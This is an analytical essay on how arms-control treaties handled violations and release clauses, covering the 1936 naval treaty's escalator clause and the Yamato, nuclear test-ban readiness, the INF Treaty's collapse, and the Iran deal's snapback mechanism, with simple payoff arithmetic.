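Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, after failing to win the same limits as Britain and the United States. This was lawful, and in response the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) conceded that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. Under the Washington terms, one country's notice ended the treaty for everybody after two years. The treaty would therefore end on 31 December 1936, the same day the 1930 treaty was due to expire.

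In the last weeks of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, the parties used Article 21 to avoid scrapping old ships. Britain invoked it to keep some cruisers. Japan wanted to keep more submarines than its quota allowed, and the United States suggested that it invoke the article too. The *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* (1936) records that a Japanese diplomat called at the State Department on 17 December and cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation", without naming any foreign ship. The Americans cared about the procedure rather than the evidence, and told him that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own security, provided that it used the article.

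Twelve days later, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan responded to Britain's retention of five light cruisers by keeping one old light cruiser of 3,120 tons. The British ships totalled about 21,000 tons, so Japan could have kept around 11,000 tons under the treaty's ratio. The exchange did not start an arms race, but the ships were ageing and the treaty was due to expire in two days.

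### What the 1936 treaty released, and when

Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and Italy did not sign its treaty. Britain, France and the United States stopped limiting total tonnage and limited only the size and guns of individual ships. Their *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* also required each party to announce its building programme every year and to send the others the details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel. It contained several safeguards, three of which mattered for battleships.

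| | Article 4 | Article 25 | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A Washington signatory has not accepted a 14-inch gun limit by 1 April 1937 | An outside power authorises, builds or acquires a ship beyond the limits | Any other change of circumstances that affects a party's security |
| **Who judges** | Nobody, since the date decides | The treaty names no judge of the fact; each party decides how far it needs to depart | The party itself |
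| **Wait** | None | Three months from the first notification | Three months from the first notification |
| **What it releases** | The gun limit rises to 16 inches | Size and gun limits, until the treaty ends | The current year's building programme |

Article 25 has a stricter trigger than its predecessor, because an actual ship must break the limits, but it restricts the response less. A party may depart from the treaty "if, and to the extent to which, he considers such departures necessary", and the departures need not be proportionate. The parties must first consult and try to keep the departures small. If they fail to agree, all of them may depart after three months, including those that never invoked the clause.

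The gun limit was the first to be relaxed. Early in 1937, the British prepared a last appeal to Tokyo. According to *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the British planned to tell Japan that every other significant naval power had accepted 14-inch guns, apart from an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Japan had to decide whether to be the only one opposed. Japan refused the 14-inch limit, and it rose to 16 inches in April.

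This response was fully automatic, and it most hurt Britain, which had argued hardest for the lower limit. Britain had laid down its new battleships in January 1937 and had already ordered 14-inch guns, which it could not change without a long delay. In an early example of readiness, the Americans had designed their next ships so that three 16-inch guns would fit where four 14-inch ones were planned, and they made the switch. Japan was planning 18.1-inch guns, so the threat of 16-inch ones can't have worried it much.

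### A battleship that nobody could confirm

Japan had been under no naval limits since 1 January 1937 and had no duty to tell anyone what it was building, according to a newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. This led to rumours about its ships. A member of Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons, and Time reported that the powers had heard of ships of 46,000 tons.

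On 5 February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded. Eden told the Commons that the three would resume their liberty of action if Japan did not give them (Hansard, 1938). Hansard records that Japan replied a week later, refusing to provide the information or to discuss future limits on tonnage or guns. The demand may have made things worse. According to Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED*, Japanese naval circles called it an affront that had hardened the more moderate officers, though they would have said the same if the navy was hiding something.

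In *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* (1938), the American chargé in London reported one quieter attempt to avoid escalation. The Japanese ambassador had called at the Foreign Office on his own initiative to ask what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The British wanted Japan to state that it had built nothing beyond the limits and did not intend to, to provide maximum figures for tonnage and guns, and to give due warning of any change. They offered Japan similar information in return and did not insist on publishing the figures. The British were not hopeful, and the attempt failed.

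The three powers now had a legal problem, because Article 25 required a ship and they had only reports of one. The *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* sets out the argument in Washington. The US Navy wanted to act alone under Article 25. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the naval conference, thought that the government could not certify that Japan had authorised or built any such ship, and preferred Article 26. But Article 26 allowed changes only to the year's building programme, while Article 25 lifted the limits on size. Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, shared Davis's doubts. In his telegram of 8 March, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (Hull, 1938), he admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence".

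Hull gave way a few days later, and in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* he proposed wording to get around the difficulty. It said that Japan's refusal to inform the parties left them no alternative but to accept the reports. Papers Past's *NAVAL FORCE* shows that Britain's formal note used much the same reasoning. In effect, the three had moved the burden of proof from themselves to Japan. They were entitled to be suspicious, because an innocent Japan could have settled the matter with one letter, but the treaty had not said that a refusal to answer counted as proof of building a ship.

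### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

Britain and the United States invoked Article 25 on 31 March 1938, but France did not. Its diplomats had said they could not be certain what Japan was building, and they feared how bigger battleships would affect the balance in Europe. In *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador*, France promised to keep to the old limits as long as no other power on the European continent exceeded them.

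The treaty itself set no new limit. The 45,000-ton ceiling was negotiated over three months. The naval history site Navy General Board corrects popular accounts, which often say the treaty raised the ceiling to that figure automatically. The Americans had wanted no ceiling. Britain needed one because it had promised Germany and the Soviet Union similar terms in separate agreements and had to tell them the new rules. By May, according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, the United States was offering either 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns or no agreed limit.

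Britain accepted the 45,000-ton limit. France also signed the protocol on 30 June, and Britain signed a parallel one with Germany the same day. According to Hansard, the First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told the Commons that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted. He said that Britain would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the present and hoped the other European navies would do the same. The Timaru Herald's *NAVAL POLICY* (1938) reported that the Soviet Union signed its own protocol in July. Italy accepted the new limit in December.

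### How far behind the matching ships were

Japan's new battleships were even larger than rumoured. The *Yamato* was about 64,000 tons, and Japan was building a sister ship, the *Musashi*. The United States responded with the *Iowa*, designed to the new 45,000-ton limit.

| Date | Japan | Treaty powers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 1937 | Lays down *Yamato* | |
| 5 February 1938 | | Ask about Japan's plans |
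| 29 March 1938 | Lays down *Musashi* | |
| 31 March 1938 | | Britain and the United States invoke Article 25 |
| 30 June 1938 | | Agree on 45,000 tons |
| 27 June 1940 | | United States lays down *Iowa* |
| 16 December 1941 | *Yamato* enters service | |
| 22 February 1943 | | *Iowa* enters service |

More than five years passed between the first Japanese keel and the first American ship of the new size. The treaty's waiting period, which worried diplomats most, took up three months of that. The United States spent most of the rest deciding to build and then building. In March 1938, the American government said publicly that it had no alternative but to believe Japan was exceeding the limits. *U.S. Reaction To War Clouds; Impressive Building Programme* (Papers Past) reports that in August the plans for 45,000-ton ships were nearly ready, and that the press expected President Roosevelt to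 approve them if he was satisfied that Japan was doing so.

Japan's advantage was smaller than five years, because a battleship is useful only once it is in service, and *Yamato* entered service fourteen months before *Iowa*. Japan took 49 months to build its ship, while the United States took 32, which made up for much of the American late start. A fourteen-month gap could still be dangerous if something decisive happened during it, and *Yamato* entered service nine days after Pearl Harbor. Aircraft carriers turned out to matter far more than battleships in the Pacific, but nobody who drafted the treaty was relying on that.

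The *Iowa* did not fully match *Yamato* either. It was some 19,000 tons lighter and had smaller guns. Japanese planners had counted on this because American battleships had to fit through the locks of the Panama Canal, and they judged that a ship narrow enough to do so could not carry guns as big as *Yamato*'s. They had chosen to compete on the size of ships and guns, where the United States would find it hardest to use its freedom to match them.

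### Does matching deter?

Matching is about as credible as a response can be, because an American battleship served the United States whether or not it punished Japan. Britain, by contrast, would have had to fight for the Rhineland on behalf of somebody else. Matching also doesn't require showing that the other side committed a violation, which mattered here because *Yamato* broke no treaty.

But a country with the right to match might not use it. The American cruiser fleet was still below its treaty limit when that limit expired, so a rival could reasonably doubt that the United States would rush to exceed it.

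A deeper problem is that release from the limits does not threaten a state that would rather have no agreement. In the arithmetic of the first section, even the mildest response left the defector a little worse off than the 3 it got from complying. Suppose instead that it thinks it would do slightly better without an agreement, so that P = 3.2. The required δ is then (5 − 3)/(5 − 3.2), or about 1.1, and since δ cannot exceed 1, no amount of patience would make it comply. The officers who pushed Japan out of the treaties held roughly this view of them. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had negotiated the Washington treaty for Japan, had thought by contrast that limits held back the richer United States more than they held back Japan. He was right, because in 1940 Congress authorised an expansion of the US fleet by about 70%, which Japan could not match. If Japan's navy had expected this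 six years earlier, the threat of it would have been a good deterrent.

The escalator clause kept the rest of the agreement going. The Washington treaty had ended for all five powers when one of them gave notice. In 1938 the parties changed one limit, kept the 16-inch limit on guns, and continued to tell each other what they were building. This lasted until September 1939, when Britain and France suspended the treaty because they were at war. *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (Bullitt, 1939) passed on to Washington France's note, which relied on a separate clause that allowed suspension in wartime.

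The weakness of the release was that it could not be aimed at Japan alone. Every navy bound by the treaty got the same extra 10,000 tons, including Germany's, which was France's main worry. Germany was already cheating without France or Britain knowing. The *Bismarck*, which it had laid down in 1936 and declared at 35,000 tons, came out at over 41,000. Some AI companies have adopted clauses that let them relax a safeguard when a rival does without it, and these clauses have the same weakness.

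A navy can also try to match ships that do not exist. Soon after the invocation, The Harvard Crimson's *Japan Builds New Fleet* (1938) reported that the US Navy had learned of a powerful new type of Japanese "super-cruiser". Japan was building no such ship. Rumours like this one helped persuade the Americans to order large cruisers of their own, the Alaska class, and Japan then drew up plans for super-cruisers, largely in response.

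## The nuclear test ban, the INF Treaty and readiness to respond

The United States was slow to respond to the *Yamato*. In 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, tried to shorten any similar delay in advance. They would support a treaty banning most nuclear tests only if the government stayed ready to resume testing. The collapse of an informal halt to testing two years earlier had caught the United States unprepared.

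### The moratorium of 1958–1961

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The suspension came with no inspection rights. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The United States and Britain stopped testing, but the Soviet Union continued for a few more days. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would keep to the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union did not test again that year, so Eisenhower preserved the moratorium by not responding.

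A year later, Eisenhower loosened the moratorium. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced that it would expire on 31 December and that the United States would then be "free to resume" testing. He promised to give notice before any test and said that laboratory experiments would continue. Steeves (2020), in *Ready, Set, Getting to Go*, a study of American test readiness, dates the first of eight underground safety experiments at Los Alamos to 12 January 1960. These hydronuclear tests released a little nuclear energy, typically less than the conventional explosives that set them off. The moratorium had no text to settle whether they broke it, and governments still argue about tests that small.

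Eisenhower had kept the right to resume nuclear testing, but his officials let the country's ability to do so decline. In January 1960 the Defense Department decided it no longer needed to be able to restart atmospheric tests at Eniwetok, in the Pacific, within twelve months. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed the weapons, planned to cut the contractors there from 450 to about 300. Los Alamos had holes in Nevada for tests of up to about a kiloton, but it was short of cable and winches. When the commission's general manager approved limited preparations in June 1961, he wanted them to involve as few people and as little activity as possible.

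The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded its first device on 1 September. The United States responded quickly with a small underground test in Nevada on 15 September, but underground testing was a poor substitute for atmospheric testing. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told colleagues that it was much slower than expected and gave much worse measurements, according to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of State Department documents. Some officials also complained that neutral countries gave the United States no credit for staying underground. American atmospheric tests began on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

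By then the Soviet series was long over. Steeves counts 57 Soviet tests before the end of 1961, including the largest explosion in history. Time reported that the United States planned only about 35 tests, none above 15 megatons, whereas the largest Soviet blast had reached an estimated 58. Technical unreadiness explains only part of the American delay, because President John F. Kennedy also took months to decide. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, conclude that pressure for testing on both sides ended the moratorium. The Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, may simply have been the first to give in to that pressure.

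### Four safeguards

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests avoided the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. A party could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

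The Joint Chiefs asked for four safeguards, which Steeves traces to the surprise of 1961. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, gave the Senate criteria for judging whether the administration's plans were adequate, and Kennedy wrote to Senate leaders about the safeguards. Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The costs below, in millions of dollars, come from the State Department's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* and cover only the Defense Department's share.

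| Safeguard | What it required | 1964 | 1965 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underground testing** | A vigorous and continuing test programme | 9.5 | 22.6 |
| **Laboratories** | Modern facilities that would attract and keep good scientists | 45.9 | 49.8 |
| **Readiness** | The means to resume atmospheric tests promptly | 88.0 | 77.4 |
| **Monitoring** | Better detection of violations and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear work | 101.1 | 127.6 |
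| **Total** | | 244.5 | 277.4 |

The $88 million for readiness in 1964 would be more than $900 million today. The Atomic Energy Commission requested another $17.9 million, mostly for laboratory buildings, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963). The request included $255,000 to extend a cafeteria at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Even a cafeteria could help maintain readiness, because scientists who can no longer test designs freely may leave for another field, and a government can't replace experienced people in a few months.

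Under the readiness safeguard, the United States was to be able to test promptly if the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty. It was also to be able to do so if Washington considered atmospheric tests essential to national security, even if no other country had violated the treaty.

In September 1964 the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Tests* reported plans for a dry run near Johnston Island, in the Pacific, using aircraft and unloaded nuclear weapons. The aim was to be able to resume testing within two or three months of a Soviet breach. By 1965 the U.S. government could do so within two months, at least for bombs dropped from aircraft and some missile launches, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970). The United States could therefore finish preparing before Soviet tests became lawful if Moscow gave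 the three months' notice the treaty required. If Moscow cheated, the delay would be about a quarter of what it had been in 1961–62.

The arrangement lasted about four years. In October 1969 the commission and the Defense Department cut the programme's budget and accepted a slower response. They halved contractor support, stopped joint exercises and sold or reassigned construction equipment. In Hawaii the commission lent most of one base to the Post Office and others but kept a right to return. Planners now expected to need five or six months for the first tests of new devices and twelve to fourteen months for high-altitude tests of Spartan, a missile interceptor, so a Soviet withdrawal notice would no longer have given them enough time.

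By the mid-1970s the Johnston Island installation cost $12 million a year and needed six months to get ready, according to Salient's *A Return to U.S. Atmospheric Tests* (1976), an article in a New Zealand student newspaper that drew on American budget hearings. President Gerald Ford then dropped the word "promptly" from the readiness requirement, and the programme wound down. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still rated support for readiness as adequate, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980), though the weaker requirement made that easier to achieve. They rated support for underground testing and the laboratories as only marginally adequate.

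Underground testing continued until 1992. It produced new weapons every year, so it had supporters whether or not the Soviet Union broke the treaty. Readiness to resume atmospheric testing was useful only if the treaty failed, and it looked more wasteful each year the treaty held.

### Readiness under a complete ban

A ban on all tests would end the underground testing programme that had kept people and equipment in practice. When President Jimmy Carter's administration considered a temporary ban in 1978, the Joint Chiefs thought that safeguards assuring a return to testing when the ban expired would offset some of the military risk. But a few months later they doubted that a treaty with such an assurance, in the form of an announced option to resume testing, would do much to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

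Congress later required the Secretary of Energy, under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear test ban readiness program*, to support research that would preserve knowledge of weapon design and effects if testing was reduced or stopped. In 1993, after a Chinese test, President Bill Clinton ordered the government to maintain the ability to resume underground tests within two to three years.

In 1995, Clinton made his support for a comprehensive test ban conditional on six safeguards. Computer simulation and experiments without a nuclear explosion replaced underground testing, but the United States kept a basic capability to resume it. Under the sixth safeguard, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty, in consultation with Congress, if officials could no longer certify a type of American weapon that was critical to deterrence. This was a contingency plan for American withdrawal, and it could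 be used even if every other party complied.

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The 1963 safeguards had reassured senators who could expect hundreds more underground tests, but under the new safeguards senators would have to trust methods without any tests to check them.

Steeves found in 2020 that much of the capacity to resume testing had decayed. Nevada still had 33 drilled holes, but workers had salvaged the crane needed to lower a device into one. The cables that stop radioactive gas from leaking had lain in the desert for almost thirty years, and no manufacturer supplied replacements. Steeves worried more about the loss of people. At their peak the test programmes had employed about 4,000 people at Los Alamos and 7,000 at the Nevada site, but few with direct experience remained. He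 thought it would be hard to resume testing even within two to three years.

### Can a state be too ready?

The equipment that makes a response faster and more believable would also make it easier for the responder to break the agreement. If ending the agreement becomes easy, each side has less reason to preserve it.

The figures from the first section show how these effects compete. In the basic case, cutting the delay from four periods to one lowered the required δ from 0.84 to 0.50. Suppose both sides gain this speed by staying ready. Paying for upkeep while they comply reduces R from 3 to 2.8, and preparation raises P, each side's payoff if the agreement collapses. If P rises from 1 to 1.5, the condition becomes δ ≥ (5 − 2.8)/(5 − 1.5), or about 0.63, so readiness still helps a good deal compared with the original 0.84. If P rises to 2.5, the required δ is 0.88, and the agreement is more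 fragile than it was with slow responses and no preparation.

The size of the rise in P matters most, but an opponent can only guess at it. Preparations for a reply look much like preparations for a first move. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that early in 1962 Kennedy insisted that a treaty must include inspection against Soviet test preparations. Little more than a year later, his administration was promising the Senate that it would keep up American test preparations. The officials who tried to keep the work of June 1961 small presumably saw how it would look if it became known.

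An openly announced drill without explosives, like the one planned for 1964, is easier to interpret than hidden work. Preparations are also easier to interpret if the time a party needs to resume testing roughly matches the treaty's notice period. If a partner must give three months' notice, a party that can resume in two months is ready enough, and one that can resume overnight is much readier than it needs to be.

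### Lessons by 2001

When Roberts reviewed enforcement in 2001, the United States had joined more than thirty arms-control measures, many of which had a commission or conference for handling complaints. These bodies could discuss violations but not correct them. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, called the US–Soviet commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Roberts found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime like Russia's.

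The UN Security Council was supposed to be the last resort. It agreed on disarming Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but some permanent members wanted to trade in Iraqi oil again, and by early 1998 Iraq had divided the Council enough to prevent military action. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons that year, the five permanent members agreed on the restraint they wanted, but the United States found little or no support for economic penalties. Roberts reported one success for sanctions, which the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited with helping to influence North Korea in the 1990s.

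Roberts wanted governments to prepare defences and the ability to strike a violator's weapons, as well as diplomatic coalitions. He expected isolated states such as Iraq and North Korea to pose the main threat, and thought the major powers broadly agreed on the value of the treaties. The next big dispute involved Russia, which could veto anything the Council proposed.

### A violation with no agreed response

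The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001. Disputes went to a joint commission in which neither side could outvote the other.

In July 2014 the United States declared that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. The tests had begun in the late 2000s, and Washington had raised them privately in 2013. It later identified the missile as the 9M729 and explained how it thought Russia had hidden the violation. The INF Treaty allowed flights of more than 500 kilometres from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to American intelligence, Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flew the same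 missile a shorter distance from a mobile one, so each flight could look lawful by itself.

The United States had no agreed response. In December 2014 a Pentagon official listed options for Congress, including defences against the missile, weapons to destroy it before launch and new American strike forces. These resembled the preparations Roberts had recommended, but the government had not yet chosen among them. It wanted to save the treaty, and many allies had not accepted its evidence, most of which was secret. By early 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile.

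The United States began preparing its response only after the violation. The first concrete countermeasures came in December 2017, more than three years after the finding, when the Trump administration restricted trade with two Russian companies involved with the missile and began research on an American ground-launched missile. The treaty permitted such research as long as nobody flight-tested the missile.

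| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | United States declares a violation |
| December 2017 | United States announces countermeasures |
| 20 October 2018 | Trump says that the United States will leave |
| 4 December 2018 | United States gives Russia 60 days to return to compliance |
| 2 February 2019 | United States suspends its obligations and starts the six-month withdrawal period; Russia also suspends |
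| 2 August 2019 | Treaty ends |
| 18 August 2019 | United States tests a missile that the treaty had banned |

NATO's foreign ministers backed the American finding on the day the United States gave its 60-day notice. Unlike earlier American protests, the notice had a deadline and a definite consequence. But Trump had already announced that he was leaving the treaty, and his officials also complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and had many missiles of the kind it banned. Russia could reasonably doubt that giving up the 9M729 would keep the United States in the treaty.

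Russia denied the violation throughout. It first said that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After they named it, Russia said that the missile's range was 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it showed a launcher and the missile's container to journalists and foreign officers. The Americans did not attend, and a static display could not show how far the missile would fly.

Moscow charged in turn that the launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the target rockets used in missile-defence tests were banned missiles. Washington rejected all three charges. The Romanian complaint was the strongest. In August 2019 the United States tested a Tomahawk from the same family of launcher, although the Pentagon said that the system differed from the one in Romania.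 None of this would excuse the 9M729 if the American evidence was right, but it gave other governments a reason to describe the matter as a quarrel between two accusers, and no court could rule on the dispute.

Twenty months of preparation made the quick test possible, but fielding a usable force took much longer. The US Army first sent its new launchers abroad in 2024, to the Philippines. A plan agreed before 2014 could have shortened that delay considerably. It is more doubtful that such a plan would have stopped Russia, because Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that the treaty bound Russia while its neighbours built what they liked. As with the naval matching clauses, a simple release from the limits offered him part of what he wanted.

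### Testing and missile limits in 2026

After the INF Treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy the previously banned missiles in any region before the United States did. It dropped this promise in August 2025, citing American deployments. New START, the last treaty limiting how many nuclear warheads the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February 2026.

The halt to nuclear testing is also in doubt. In October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the order went to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and that his officials failed to clarify what he meant. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reported a consensus among specialists that full American tests would lead other countries to follow and give them a chance to catch up. The United States has data from 1,054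 tests, more than any other state, so it has the most to lose from a new round.

In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States was ready to match the low-yield nuclear tests it accuses China and Russia of conducting. His main evidence was a magnitude 2.75 event in China on 22 June 2020, recorded in neighbouring Kazakhstan, which he believed was an explosion muffled by a large underground cavity. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) also reports reasons for doubt. China called the accusation "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence in satellite images. The organisation that monitors for the test-ban treaty had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but it can detect only explosions equivalent to about 500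 tonnes of TNT or more.

The American position is therefore to match Chinese tests even when they are too small for the international monitors to check. This makes it hard for the United States to prove to others that China tested, and for China to disprove the accusation. If Washington responds with a test of its own, governments that doubt the accusation will regard the United States as the defector.

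Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the test ban treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reported in September that 179 states had ratified it. The treaty is still not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but blames Washington for the deadlock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives, meant to help the United States recognise the kind of muffled nuclear test that it accuses China of conducting.

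## The Iran nuclear deal and the automatic return of sanctions

Iraq escaped enforcement in the late 1990s partly by dividing the UN Security Council. The governments that negotiated with Iran in 2015 feared that Russia or China might one day protect Iran in the same way, so they added a snapback, which would restore the suspended sanctions without a new vote in favour of them. France, Germany and Britain triggered it in August 2025. Most of the Council holds that the sanctions returned thirty days later, but Russia and China maintain that they never did.

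The other parties to the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were the United States, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level that suits power reactors, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%. The limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked compliance, and in return Iran got relief from UN, European and American sanctions.

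### How the snapback reverses the veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A violator with one permanent member on its side can therefore block new sanctions. *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, avoided this problem by having the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief rather than on whether to reimpose sanctions.

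1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notice.
4. If the Council has not adopted it, six older sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight, Greenwich time, after the thirtieth day.

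A permanent member can bring the sanctions back by vetoing the draft resolution that would keep them lifted. It cannot use its veto to keep them lifted, because the draft must pass with at least nine votes and no veto from any other permanent member. The Council may also "decide otherwise" before the deadline, but that takes another resolution, which any permanent member can veto.

The complaining state decides for itself whether a breach has occurred. It can also stop the sanctions from returning by telling the Council within the thirty days that it considers the issue resolved. Read literally, the text gives Iran the same right to complain, but an Iranian notice about American non-performance would begin the thirty-day process for restoring sanctions against Iran.

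Paragraph 36 of the deal itself sets out a slower procedure for disputes. A Joint Commission of all the parties has 15 days to settle a complaint, and their foreign ministers have another 15. Either side in the dispute can ask a three-member board for a non-binding opinion. After a final five days in the commission, a complainant who is still dissatisfied may go to the Security Council, stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", or do both. The whole process, from complaint to sanctions, takes 65 days if nobody extends it, far less than a breakout time of a year.

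### Why the Europeans waited

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the snapback would expire with it. A notice took thirty days to work, so it had to be sent by about 17 September.

An expiry date gives the responder a reason to wait until the last period and then act. In the earlier example, responding brought a benefit of 4.5 and a loss of 4, for a net gain of 0.5. Suppose that holding the threat for one more period is worth 0.3, because the other side shows some restraint while it might still be used. Waiting one period and then responding is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 from responding now, so the responder waits. In the last period it can no longer wait, so it responds and gains 0.5 rather than nothing. The violator can make the same calculation, and it has little to fear for years but much more as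 the date approaches, unless it can persuade the responder to let the deadline pass.

### The American exit and Iran's reductions

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles and that its limits would expire. By the definition used here, the United States defected first, because the IAEA had found Iran in compliance and paragraph 26 of the deal committed the American administration not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted.

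The same paragraph recorded Iran's intention to treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran's UN mission points to three letters from August 2018 to April 2019 in which Iran claimed to have invoked paragraph 36 and warned that it would reduce its compliance "gradually and based on a planned timetable". Iran waited a year before announcing its first reductions on 8 May 2019. According to *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*, an encyclopedia article, it threatened to go further in 60 days unless it received protection from American sanctions.

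Iran's first steps were small. *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025), the letter that later carried the E3's notice to the Council, cites IAEA figures from November 2019. Iran then had 372.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, against a limit of 300, and was enriching to 4.5%. It had also restarted enrichment at Fordow, an underground site where the deal prohibited it. Three months later, it had 132.7 tonnes of heavy water, against a limit of 130. Iran said it would reverse all these steps if the others returned to their obligations. Iran had the kind of graduated response that France lacked in 1936, but to Europe the same steps looked like salami tactics.

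The American sanctions also weakened the European threat, because Iran had already lost most of the relief that the snapback would take away. In the first section's basic case, complying brought 3 and the required δ was 0.50. If complying under American sanctions brings only 1.2, the required δ rises to (5 − 1.2)/(5 − 1), or 0.95.

In December 2020, days after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament took some of the next decisions away from the government. It passed a law that required enrichment to 20%. The law also required the government to end the wider inspections Iran had accepted under the deal if relief for oil and banking did not arrive within two months. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the law but carried it out. Enrichment to 20% began in January 2021, and the wider inspections stopped on 23 February, although a temporary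 arrangement let the agency's cameras keep recording. The law worked much as Schelling described when he wrote about delegating decisions to somebody with different motives.

In April 2021, after sabotage at its Natanz enrichment plant, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. Talks to restore the deal produced two draft settlements in 2022, but according to the E3, Iran rejected both. By May 2025, Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and its total stockpile of enriched uranium was more than forty times the deal's limit. American officials put its breakout time at about a week or less, so even the last thirty days of the snapback procedure would take longer than the defection it was meant to counter.

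### The American attempt of 2020

The United States tried to use the snapback two years after leaving the deal. A UN arms embargo on Iran was to expire in October 2020, and the Council had rejected an American resolution to extend it. On 20 August the United States notified the Council of Iran's non-performance.

The United States argued, in a paper that the United Nations (2020) circulated, that by leaving the deal it had ended only a non-binding political arrangement. It said Resolution 2231 was a separate text that listed the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants", and that no later resolution had removed the country from the list. This argument has some merit. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, observes that the deal has no withdrawal clause and that the resolution does not specify what happens to the snapback when a government stops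 meeting its commitments. But it also thinks the list may only identify who the participants were in July 2015.

Almost nobody accepted the American claim. According to a memo published by Just Security (2020), only the United States and the Dominican Republic supported it among the Council's fifteen members. The Council's president declined to act on the notice. Washington announced in September that the sanctions were back, but other governments carried on as before, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The United States could not make the mechanism work without persuading other governments that it had the right to start it.

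### Thirty days in 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The E3 say they took no part in planning or carrying out the attacks.

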